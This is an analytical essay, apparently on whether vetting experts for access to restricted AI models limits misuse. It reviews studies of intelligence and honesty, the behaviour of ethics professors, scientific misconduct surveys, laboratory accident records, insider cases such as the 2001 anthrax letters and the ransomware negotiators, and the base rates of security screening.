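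Some evidence suggests that intelligent people also behave well toward partners they won't deal with again. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier one-off game in which the first player could send money to a second, who could then send some back. More intelligent people sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to those who had trusted them but less to those who hadn't. This looks like a sense of fairness that depends on how the other player has behaved.

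A scientist who expects to spend thirty years in her field has a selfish reason to treat her colleagues well, because she will have to keep working with them. She has much less to lose if she is about to leave or believes nobody could trace a theft to her. Companies that identify their users and can close their accounts also give a selfish but intelligent user a reason to behave. This supports using those controls, but it isn't evidence of the user's good character.

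### Honesty as a trait

Psychologists measure character more directly with questionnaires. One widely used set of traits includes honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 23 samples totaling 32,165 people and found a correlation of 0.02 between this trait and intelligence, with a margin of error from -0.01 to 0.04. The correlation was 0.01 for fairness and 0.06 for avoiding greed. In a different questionnaire, dutifulness correlated with intelligence at -0.01.

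By the selection rule used earlier, people 2 standard deviations above average in intelligence would be only 0.04 standard deviations above average in honesty-humility. About 48% of them would score below the public average on that trait, compared with 50% of people chosen at random.

Dishonest people can lie about their honesty on a questionnaire. If less intelligent people exaggerate their honesty more, this could hide a real link between intelligence and honesty. But intelligent people may be better at guessing which answer sounds good, which could make the link look stronger than it is. The result is therefore weaker evidence than its sample size suggests, but finding so small a link among 32,000 people is still some evidence against the view that intelligent people are much more honest.

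Intelligence could reduce crime without making anyone more honest. Stewart-Williams suggests that intelligent people have more self-control, think further ahead and have better legal ways to get what they want. A well-paid engineer, for example, doesn't need to rob a shop. But if someone offered her several years' salary for a copy of her employer's data, and she thought she could avoid being caught, thinking ahead might no longer restrain her.

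Intelligence doesn't seem to make people less ethical. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits at age 48* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier meta-analyses linked psychopathy to slightly lower intelligence. But a company can infer very little about people's honesty from their intelligence.

### The conduct of ethics professors

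Expertise in ethics might seem the kind most likely to improve people's conduct. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) by surveying professors at universities in five American states. They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, 58% of those they contacted. They asked the professors how good or bad various actions were, and then what they did themselves, on matters such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother.

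The ethicists had stricter views on some of these issues, but didn't behave significantly better on any. For example, 60% of them thought it was wrong to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten it at their last evening meal.

The researchers also checked some of the professors' answers by sending them e-mails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists replied to 62% and non-philosophers to 58%, a difference that could easily be chance, according to BioEdge. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of their students' e-mails replied to about 64% of the researchers' e-mails. In earlier work, Schwitzgebel had found that ethics books were more likely to be missing from academic libraries than other philosophy books. But environmental ethicists left less rubbish behind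 at conferences.

A repeat of the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries gave much the same result, except that ethicists there held stricter views on eating meat and reported eating less of it. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) later repeated the survey in mainland China and again found few differences. Only 8% of those contacted replied, compared with about 30% in the German-language study, and ethicists were about three times as likely to reply as the other professors. If the more conscientious ethicists were the ones who replied, the survey should have found a larger difference in ethicists' favor.

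The comparison was between ethicists and other professors, so it doesn't show whether professors as a whole behave better than the public. Whether someone answers e-mails is also weak evidence of how they would handle a virus. Safety training may well work better than moral philosophy, because it teaches specific habits and supervisors can check whether people follow them. But a company shouldn't assume that a user who has taken a course in research ethics, or can explain clearly why misuse is wrong, is less likely to misuse its model.

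### Misconduct that scientists admit

Inventing data is closer to the kind of rule-breaking that matters here, because the scientist is at work, understands the rule and usually has nobody watching. The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity asked researchers in every field about the previous three years. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, estimated from 6,813 responses that 4.3% had made up data (fabrication) and 4.2% had manipulated real data or results (falsification). About 51% said they frequently committed at least one of 11 lesser breaches, such as keeping poor notes or leaving out a study's flaws.

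Few people will admit to fraud if an employer might find out, so the survey used randomised response for the two most serious questions. In a simple version of this method, everyone secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a 1 must answer yes, those who roll a 6 must answer no, and everyone else answers honestly. A yes therefore doesn't prove that someone fabricated data, but researchers can still estimate how many people did. If nobody had, about 16.7% would answer yes because of the die. If 19.5% answer yes, the extra 2.8 points must come from the two-thirds who answered honestly, which implies that about 4.3% of people had fabricated data.

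The method protects respondents well, but small mistakes in following it can greatly distort the estimate. With this die, if nobody had fabricated anything but about 9% of respondents picked yes or no at random without reading the instructions, the estimate would still be around 4.3%. Mistakes can just as easily lower the estimate. An honest person who rolls a 1 may not want to confess to something she hasn't done. If one in ten such people answered no, the estimate would fall by 2.5 percentage points.

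Low participation may also have skewed the Dutch results. The response rate was about 21% where the researchers could calculate it, and the scientists who didn't respond may have been busier than those who did, or more likely to have committed misconduct. Daniele Fanelli's review *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once in their careers. The Dutch figures are higher even though they cover only three years. Better anonymity may have produced more honest answers, or careless answers may have inflated the figures.

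Nobody asked the public comparable questions, so these surveys can't show whether scientists are more or less honest than other people. They do suggest that a good deal of misconduct persists despite scientific training and credentials. If the Dutch estimate is right and applies elsewhere, 1,000 approved scientists would include about 43 who had recently made up data, with the same degrees and job titles as the rest. Researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct were less likely to report committing it. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments on cooperation, where good behaviour depended on what people stood to lose.

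### From common offences to rare catastrophes

A scientist who invents a data point is very unlikely to want to start an epidemic, and someone who did want to might have an excellent research record. The worst outcomes depend on a tiny number of people, and studies of ordinary misconduct contain almost none of them. If one man in a million would deliberately release a dangerous pathogen if he could, we would expect even the Swedish study, with its 700,514 men, to include fewer than one.

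Supporters of selecting for intelligence could point out that the link between lower intelligence and offending extends to serious crimes. On the Swedish nine-point scale, men convicted of homicide averaged 3.6, against 5.2 for men with no violent conviction, which counts against the idea that the worst offenders are usually brilliant. But a killing in a drunken argument takes no planning, while a person who meant to misuse a restricted AI model would have to qualify for access and then avoid suspicion while using it. Both are easier for someone intelligent and patient. The criminologists Mears and Cochran, whom Oleson quotes in *High-IQ Crime*, suggest that offending at the top of the IQ range may need a different explanation from offending elsewhere.

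Suppose, generously, that the link with violent crime carries over, and that very able people are only a sixth as likely as others to want a catastrophe. If one in a million members of the public wants one, 10,000 people chosen at random would include an average of 0.01 such people, and 10,000 very able people would include about 0.002. Both numbers are so small that the difference between them matters less than who decides to apply. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe could train as a biologist to get access, even if such people are rare among biologists.

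## What accident records from high-containment laboratories show

Scientists who would never harm anyone deliberately can still have accidents, and high-containment laboratories, where only trained and approved people work, have had quite a few. These laboratories make up the top two of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for those that can cause moderate illness, such as *Salmonella*. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause severe or fatal disease, including the SARS virus, and staff need special training to work there, according to *Enhancing safety with an AI-empowered assessment and monitoring system for BSL-3 facilities*. Level 4 is for the most dangerous microbes. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* describes how level 3 laboratories also have double doors and air filters, and keep their air pressure low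 so that air leaks in rather than out.

High-containment laboratories are a fair test of expert-only access because they choose people in a similar way. In the United States, an institution that wants to keep a pathogen or toxin on the official list of "select agents" must register with the government, describe the work and name everyone who will have access. The FBI then checks each person's records. But the laboratories also have airlocks and safety cabinets, so a good safety record may be due more to the equipment than to the people.

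### Infections since 2000

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched journals, databases and online reports for infections that people caught while working or studying in laboratories. They found 94 reports describing 309 infections, eight of them fatal.

Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) reports this result as avoidable human error making up nearly 70% of known causes. But the 69% is a share of all the infections, including 41 whose cause was unknown or unstated. Excluding those, the share is about 80%.

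Most of these errors probably happened outside high containment. One type of *Salmonella* caused 154 of the infections, and 150 of those came from procedural errors. The largest outbreak had 109 cases across 38 US states, among students in teaching laboratories, staff in clinical laboratories, and some of their children. Procedural errors caused 64 (41%) of the other 155 infections, and 54% of those with a known cause.

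Blacksell and colleagues recorded each pathogen's official risk group, a ranking of danger from 1 to 4, but not the biosafety level of the laboratory. They found 39 infections with group 3 pathogens and three with group 4 pathogens. Another 12 involved pathogens that some countries put in group 2 and others in group 3. So between 42 and 54 of the 309 infections, or 14% to 17%, involved microbes that scientists would usually handle at high containment. Probably fewer of these infections happened in high-containment laboratories, because a hospital technician may open a patient's sample at an ordinary bench before anyone knows what is in it.

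"Procedural error" is also a broad category. It includes both suspected and confirmed breaches of safety procedures, and both carelessness and inadequate training. A technician who ignores her training and one whose employer never trained her would both count, although only the first has shown poor judgment.

A later review by some of the same researchers, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), covered three more years and found many more infections, with 712 cases in 250 reports from 2000 to 2024. Research laboratories had 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories had 227 infections and five deaths. Either kind of laboratory can work at high containment, so these totals don't show how many infections happened in high-containment laboratories.

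Three extra years alone are unlikely to have more than doubled the count, so the first review probably missed many infections. Needlestick injuries and problems with protective equipment or containment were major risk factors in both kinds of laboratory. But Dhawan and colleagues say that most causes are unknown or under-reported, so the earlier figure of 69% looks too precise.

Escapes are more relevant to high containment. Blacksell and colleagues list 16 incidents in which a pathogen got past a laboratory's safety barriers, and 13 of these involved group 3 or 4 pathogens. Of the eleven incidents with a stated cause, ten resulted from procedural errors and one from an engineering failure.

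The number of accidents is a poor guide to the harm they do. In 2019, a vaccine plant in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can cause long-lasting fever. That is 34 times the total of the 309 laboratory infections.

### A year of reports from US laboratories

The US Federal Select Agent Program publishes counts every year. At the end of 2024, it had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people approved to use select agents. It had approved 181 institutions for level 3 work and eight for level 4, with some approved for more than one level.

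In 2024, the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft. A "release" includes any incident that exposes a worker, such as a bite from an infected animal, even if nothing leaves the room. The releases exposed somebody in 231 cases, and 945 people received medical checks or treatment, but nobody became ill. The material in one of the nine losses was later found, and the other eight were record-keeping problems, such as not recording that someone had used or destroyed a sample.

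Registered institutions accounted for only 83 of the releases and 69 of the 945 people. Those 69 people amount to about eight for every 1,000 people with approval. The other 876 were at unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that found a select agent in a patient's sample.

This seems to favour the approved people, but staff at unregistered laboratories have a harder problem, since they may not know a sample is dangerous until they test it. They are also trained professionals, so the comparison isn't between experts and amateurs. Without knowing how many people work in those laboratories, we can't tell whether 876 reflects a high rate or a low one.

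The Federal Select Agent Program also says that since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among their workers and no reported illness among the public. Yet Blacksell and colleagues list two fatal plague infections in US laboratories between 2000 and 2021, and the plague bacterium is a select agent. Both statements could be true, because the programme's rules exclude some weakened strains, and the deaths may have happened before 2003 or in a laboratory it didn't regulate. But a count limited to certain pathogens in certain laboratories can leave out serious accidents.

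### SARS, 2003–2004

After the SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus in three separate accidents. Blacksell and colleagues classify all three as procedural errors, but the underlying causes were quite different.

In Singapore, a postgraduate student caught SARS in August 2003 while working on West Nile virus. An international review panel concluded that his sample had become contaminated with SARS virus in the laboratory, and criticised the laboratory's procedures, training and records. Somebody probably let the two viruses mix by mistake, but there is little sign of poor judgment by the student, who didn't know the SARS virus was there. Management failed by running a laboratory where this could happen unnoticed. The authorities identified 84 people who might have been exposed, and none became ill.

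The Taiwanese case, in December 2003, is a much clearer example of poor judgment. A senior scientist at a military institute with a level 4 laboratory cleaned up spilled waste without full protection, reportedly because he was short of time before a conference in Singapore, which he then travelled to. When he developed a fever, he stayed at home for several days before going to hospital.

He must have known the danger better than almost anyone, but he was in a hurry. His delay in seeking treatment was imprudent too, and it put other people at risk. The equipment would probably have protected him if he had used it properly. Management might also have prevented the accident by requiring a second person to approve any departure from the usual procedure. Again, nobody else caught the disease, although 74 people were possibly exposed.

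The Beijing accident did the most harm. Two researchers at the national Institute of Virology fell ill in the spring of 2004, and one infected her mother, who died. Investigators suspected that the virus came from material that staff had treated to make it safe, then moved to an ordinary laboratory without adequately checking that the treatment had worked. Blacksell and colleagues record 11 cases and 747 possible exposures for this accident. Their count of eight deaths from laboratory infections excludes the mother because she didn't work in the laboratory.

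Anyone who relied on the unchecked treatment made an individual error. If they knew nobody had checked it, they also showed poor judgment by taking a serious risk to save time. But the institute's managers should have made it impossible to move the material without proof that it was safe. The two researchers who fell ill may have had no reason to suspect anything, so choosing more careful people for their jobs might not have protected them.

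### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, 2007

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely affects people but spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and sheep. In August 2007, a laboratory strain of the virus appeared on a farm near Pirbright in southern England, where a government-funded research institute and the vaccine company Merial shared a site. The outbreak eventually reached eight farms.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that contaminated wastewater had probably leaked from the site's old, damaged drains. After heavy rain, construction vehicles may have carried contaminated soil onto nearby roads. Blacksell and colleagues therefore classify the accident as an engineering failure, the only one among the 16 escapes they list.

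The investigators didn't trace the outbreak to an individual's mistake in a laboratory. A scientist could have followed every procedure correctly and still sent the virus into a leaking drain. More intelligent or conscientious scientists would have made little difference unless they had also inspected the drains.

Both equipment and management failed at Pirbright. The people responsible for the site knew the drains were in poor condition and had discussed replacing them for years without agreeing who would pay. The government department that licensed the site also paid for some of its work, so it had a financial interest in the decision. Putting off the repair was also poor judgment, because it saved a known sum at the risk of a much larger loss. The outbreak cost the government and farmers more than £100 million.

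Those responsible may not have seen it that way at the time. A drain that hasn't yet caused an outbreak can seem safe enough, just as the space shuttle's eroded seals did to NASA's managers.

### Anthrax at the Centers for Disease Control, 2014

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly runs the select agent programme, so its scientists should know as much about laboratory safety as anyone. In June 2014, its bioterrorism response laboratory prepared anthrax samples for an experiment on faster ways to identify dangerous bacteria. Staff sent the samples to colleagues in lower-containment laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead.

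Some may have been alive. CDC offered preventive treatment to dozens of employees who might have been exposed, and nobody became ill. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited this incident and two others at CDC against Fouchier.

CDC's own investigation found individual errors. Staff had used a treatment that the laboratory hadn't approved for the purpose and sent out the samples without confirming that they were safe. It was also poor judgment to use a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have served for the experiment.

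The CDC considered the most important cause of the accident to be the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior staff. The laboratory also had no standard procedure for confirming that samples were safe to send, and the staff who received them had no particular reason to take extra precautions. The equipment wasn't to blame. A reviewer could have asked whether the experiment needed a dangerous strain at all. This fits the experiments on wise reasoning, in which people tended to ask better questions about somebody else's problem than about their own.

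Other expert institutions had similar accidents. Blacksell and colleagues list one at a British government laboratory in 2012 and another at Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, in 2015. Dugway staff shipped anthrax that they had failed to kill completely, less than a year after CDC published its findings.

In *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,126 incidents, of which 148 became outbreaks of at least five cases. The cause of the incident was the strongest predictor of an outbreak, and among causes, failure to make a pathogen harmless before handling it had the strongest link, according to CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*. One likely reason is that people who believe a sample is harmless take fewer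 precautions and share it more freely.

### Small chances over many laboratory-years

A laboratory can operate safely for decades and still belong to a group that has regular accidents. Let q be the chance that one laboratory has at least one serious accident in a year. Its chance of avoiding one is then 1 − q. If every laboratory has the same chance, and an accident at one doesn't affect the chance at another, the chance of avoiding any accident over n laboratory-years is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

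1 − (1 − q)^n

For example, if we count each of the 181 US institutions approved for level 3 work as one laboratory, they accumulate 181 laboratory-years in one year and 1,810 in ten. The table shows the chance of at least one serious accident in those laboratory-years. The values of q are illustrative, not estimates.

| Illustrative q, per laboratory-year | One year (n = 181) | Ten years (n = 1,810) |
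|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 17% |

If q is 1 in 1,000, a laboratory would have an accident once every thousand years on average. Its staff would have good reason to consider it safe, and most would never see an accident in their careers. But the group as a whole would still have an 84% chance of at least one accident each decade.

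Making every laboratory ten times safer would reduce the chance over ten years from 84% to 17%. Cutting the number of institutions from 181 to 18 would have almost the same effect without improving anyone's judgment.

The assumptions are only roughly true. Some laboratories are much safer than others, but this matters little when every q is small, because the result then depends mainly on the average. Laboratories also copy one another's methods, which matters more. If many of them adopt the same unreliable procedure, accidents will tend to come in clusters. This would make at least one accident less likely than the formula gives, but several accidents more likely.

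The lack of illness from select agents in 2024 is weak evidence that the risk is very low, as is the decade of influenza studies with no recorded infections. If each of the 181 institutions had a 0.5% chance of an infection in a year, there would still be about a 40% chance that none of them had one that year.

### Low infection rates and missing reports

Defenders of these laboratories can point out that people rarely fall ill. *Laboratory Areas*, a guide from the International Society for Infectious Diseases, gives an older estimate of one to five infections a year per 1,000 US laboratory employees. At that rate, the 8,902 people approved to use select agents would have had 9 to 45 infections in 2024, but no reported release caused an infection that year.

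This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The older estimate includes common infections such as *Salmonella*, while the official count includes only select agents. Some approved people may also spend little time in the laboratory.

Individual institutions report good records too. The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston has level 4 laboratories in two buildings, as well as lower-level laboratories. Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases* reports that the institution had disclosed 69 incidents since 2002 in which workers might have been exposed. The director of one of the two buildings, the Galveston National Laboratory, said that nobody had ever become ill from working in a laboratory there.

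Canadian law requires laboratories to report incidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022. There were nine infections from 2016 to 2021, which suggests roughly one infection for every 35 to 40 exposures. Most mistakes therefore do no lasting harm, and protective equipment and prompt treatment may explain much of this success. The low infection rate is reassuring about the laboratories, but it doesn't show that their staff make few mistakes.

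Critics reply that many accidents never enter the records. Many countries don't require laboratories to report them, according to Chatham House. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds that, apart from the rules on select agents, the United States has no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties for unsafe laboratory work. Federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research.

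Academic papers are also a poor substitute for official reports. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* identifies 71 events from news stories, books, government documents and academic papers. An earlier review that searched only academic papers found three of them.

Some infections go unreported because nobody realises where they came from. If a disease is already spreading in a city, a technician who catches it at work may assume she caught it on the bus. Other infections may go unreported because people fear for their careers or their laboratory's reputation. If the Taiwanese scientist had recovered at home, his infection might never have been counted.

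Underreporting probably makes laboratory accidents look rarer than they are but deadlier on average, because deaths and large outbreaks are harder to hide than mild infections. It may also make careful institutions look worse than careless ones, since an institution that investigates every spill will have more to report.

Even with better reporting, calculating an accident rate would require a denominator, such as the number of people at risk or the hours they worked, which most surveys lack. Canada comes closer than most countries to having one. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) report 71 exposure incidents affecting 132 people in 2024, or 67.5 incidents for every 1,000 active licences. But a licence may cover a small team or a large department, so this rate doesn't measure the risk to each person.

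The lack of denominators makes it particularly hard to compare people with different amounts of expertise. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, examined the nine Canadian infections and found that most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience. So experience doesn't rule out accidents. But if most people who work with pathogens are educated and experienced, most of those who become infected will be too, even if experience greatly reduces the risk.

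In the analysis of 1,126 incidents, the odds that an incident became an outbreak were a tenth as high when it involved a microbiologist as when it involved a clinician, according to CIDRAP. For example, if 20% of clinicians' incidents became outbreaks, about 2.4% of microbiologists' incidents would. But incidents involving microbiologists and technicians were more likely to be fatal.

Neither result shows who has better judgment. The analysis included only incidents that had already happened, so it can't show which group has more of them. The groups also do different work. A microbiologist who handles a concentrated sample may put mainly herself at risk, while a clinician may work in a hospital full of people who could catch the disease. Higher containment was linked to better outcomes in some statistical models, but CIDRAP reports that it was relatively unimportant.

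No available record compares experts with non-experts doing the same dangerous work. The students in the large *Salmonella* outbreak are the closest thing to a group of novices, but they were using a less dangerous microbe in less secure laboratories, and the outbreak also infected professional staff. To judge which group was more careful, we would need to know how many students and professionals had handled the bacteria without becoming ill.

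## What misconduct by vetted insiders shows about screening

Most people who cause laboratory accidents mean no harm, but a few insiders have deliberately done harm or are accused of it. Each passed whatever checks their employer made, so their cases help show what vetting can miss. Two of the cases here come from US biodefence laboratories and two from cybersecurity companies. AI companies now approve both kinds of institution for access to restricted models.

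### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people were infected, and five died. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. According to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), he killed himself that July while the FBI was preparing charges, so no jury weighed the evidence against him.

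The FBI's case against Ivins rested partly on genetic tests that seemed to link the spores in the letters to a flask in his keeping, and partly on his behavior. The Justice Department's *Investigative Summary* lists a threatening e-mail he sent to another scientist at the institute, threats he made in July 2008, and tests for contamination that he carried out without permission.

The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI had claimed. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, agreed that the letters contained mainly the Ames strain of anthrax. But the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the committee found science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. David Relman, the committee's vice chair, said in KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science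 in Anthrax Case* (2011) that the evidence supported a link to the flask but didn't prove it. The committee reviewed only the science, and its findings didn't contradict the FBI's conclusion about Ivins, the Associated Press (2011) noted.

Loose security at Fort Detrick adds to the doubt about who sent the anthrax. PBS's *Secret Reports* describes two reviews in which outside specialists found that anthrax stocks were poorly controlled and that dozens of former employees were still on the personnel lists. Some new staff had worked with deadly microbes before their background checks were finished. If the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the sender may still have been an insider, but more people could have reached the spores than investigators assumed.

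In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing future attacks. The panel reported in 2011 that he already had a long history of mental illness when he joined the institute in 1980, and that this would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance if officials had known about it. They could have found out from a psychiatrist he had seen. CBS News reports that he had shown her a dangerous side of himself about a year before the Army hired him, and that he named her on his disclosure forms. Background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records.

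Officials missed other warnings too. In *Risky Business*, an account published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, panel member Schouten says Ivins wrote question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on his clearance forms. Nobody asked him what they meant. His therapists had sent letters that should have raised concern, but officials didn't read them because of their "length and illegibility".

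His position didn't change much after the attacks either. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, according to CBS News, and didn't require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that investigators were suspicious of him as early as 2004. He could still work with the Ames strain until November 2007, when the Army withdrew his access after an FBI raid on his house. He lost access to all laboratories the following March, after he failed to report an accident promptly.

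The panel has weaknesses as a source. Its chair was a longtime consultant to the FBI, which paid its expenses, and the panel reviewed Ivins's record knowing that the FBI had already named him. Some people close to Ivins still believe he was innocent. But the finding about his clearance doesn't depend on his guilt. The Army gave him access to anthrax without following up on what he had written on its forms.

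Reading the records would have excluded Ivins because he broke an existing rule about clearances, but that doesn't mean the Army could have recognised a future murderer. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel didn't try to profile a bioterrorist, and no member believed that such a profile exists. The same rule would presumably have excluded people with similar histories who would never have hurt anyone.

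One of the panel's 14 recommendations was that scientists should consent to the release of their medical records (The Washington Times, 2011). This would make a case like Ivins's harder to miss. But it might also discourage scientists from seeking treatment or being frank with a therapist, and their records would then contain less relevant information.

### Damaged protective equipment at Fort Detrick

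A more recent case comes from the Integrated Research Facility, another laboratory on the same Army base. It belongs to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and studies Ebola and other deadly viruses. On 29 April 2025, the US health department halted work there in what it called a "safety stand-down". *Elfreth Joins Maryland Delegation Demanding Answers*, from Representative Elfreth's office, describes allegations that a researcher had deliberately damaged protective equipment during a personal dispute. An unnamed health department official told Fox News that two researchers had fallen out over a romantic relationship, and that one had made holes in the other's equipment.

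These remain allegations, and the most detailed account comes from an anonymous official. The laboratory's future was still unclear almost eleven months later. Members of Congress asked about its status, and about a restructuring that had placed it under another part of the institute, in a letter published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026) on 18 March.

If the official's account is right, this insider was very different from the one the FBI described in 2001. The insider targeted a single colleague over a quarrel that probably began after both researchers had started work. If so, a background check before they started could not have found the grudge, though someone who worked beside them might have noticed it later.

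### Ransomware and stolen hacking tools

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until the victim pays the attacker. Many victims hire incident responders to investigate the attack and restore their systems, and some also hire a negotiator to deal with the criminals. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* describes two such professionals who carried out attacks themselves. Ryan Goldberg worked for the incident response firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin was a negotiator at DigitalMint. With a third man, Angelo Martino, they attacked several US organisations between April and December 2023.

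Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to obstruct commerce by extortion, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A federal judge in Florida sentenced each to four years in spring 2026. Martino, also a ransomware negotiator, pleaded guilty that April and received a prison sentence later that year. Authorities seized $10 million of his assets, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

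These men had the kind of job that AI companies treat as a reason to grant access. OpenAI's lower tier for cybersecurity, for example, covers incident response. A company that checked Goldberg's identity, employer and stated purpose in early 2023 would have confirmed that he worked at a real security firm and had an obvious use for the tool.

The other case involved a much more senior insider, Peter Williams, who was an executive at Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools. He stole some of them and sold them to a Russian broker. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he must serve three years of supervised release after prison and forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency and a house.

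SecurityWeek reported that Williams had blamed a leak of hacking tools on one of Trenchant's developers and fired him. Misconduct by someone with that authority is a particular problem for AI companies that let approved organisations choose and supervise their own users. A manager with a good reputation may decide which employees get an account and also be the first to hear about anything suspicious. If he is the one misusing access, the organisation's internal controls may protect him.

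All four men seem to have been good at their jobs. Nothing in the court outcomes suggests they misunderstood the rules or the harm they were doing. They lacked ethical restraint, and their employers had hired them for other qualities.

### Whom the laboratory checks refuse

The FBI conducts a security risk assessment of people who want to work with select agents in the United States. Applicants give fingerprints and answer questions about criminal history, illegal drug use, mental health and military discharge, and the FBI checks this information against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases.

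Federal law bars several groups of people:

- anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives and unlawful drug users
- people in the country illegally, and most citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism
- anyone whom a court or similar authority has found mentally incompetent or dangerous, or has committed to a mental institution
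- anyone with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- people whom the authorities reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

The FBI rarely finds a reason to refuse an applicant. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, or about 0.4%. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one fell under the mental health rule. Four appealed and lost. Refusals ranged from 10 to 30 a year between 2015 and 2023. The approvals include renewals and people who work at more than one institution, so the refusal rate among new applicants may be higher.

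One reason for the low rate is that employers do their own checks first. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, gave this explanation in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), when refusals were also below 1%. It added that the prospect of an FBI check may deter unsuitable people from applying. Both explanations are plausible, but the rate would be just as low if dangerous applicants were rare or if the check couldn't recognise them.

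The check is good at finding things that leave an official record. None of the 18 refusals was for suspected terrorism, and none of the legal categories covers a person who resents his employer, needs money or is angry with a colleague. Ivins's outpatient treatment alone wouldn't have barred him, because the mental health rule requires a formal ruling or commitment to an institution.

Insider cases give a one-sided picture of how well screening works, because most of its successes, if there are any, go unrecorded. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) observes that the accused in a number of major US espionage and terrorism cases had already passed their screening. This is partly inevitable, since someone whom an employer rejects never becomes an insider, and someone who sees the FBI form and decides not to apply leaves no record.

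For the same reason, the four cases show that vetted people can do serious harm, but not how often they do. Nobody knows how many incident responders have attacked a company without being detected. Biology at least has a count of the people with access, and NSABB judged from history that the risk from insiders was probably quite small. The Federal Select Agent Program reported 14 security matters to the FBI in 2024, including nine losses, a trespasser, a suspicious e-mail and a former employee associated with a loss.

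The programme's 21 years without a reported illness among the public are still compatible with an average of one illness every seven years, by the statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier. The number of attacks that screening prevented could therefore be zero or several, and so could the number it failed to prevent.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Testing people more thoroughly may be of limited help to laboratories, because when very few people are dangerous, even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag people who aren't. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why with an example about spies in government laboratories. A polygraph measures heart rate and other bodily signs during questioning, and an examiner uses the results to judge whether the person is lying.

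Suppose a government has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and its polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90. This means roughly that a random spy would look more deceptive than a random loyal employee nine times out of ten. The committee thought real polygraphs were less accurate than this.

The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The table gives the committee's figures for two such thresholds. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

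| | Low bar for suspicion | High bar for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
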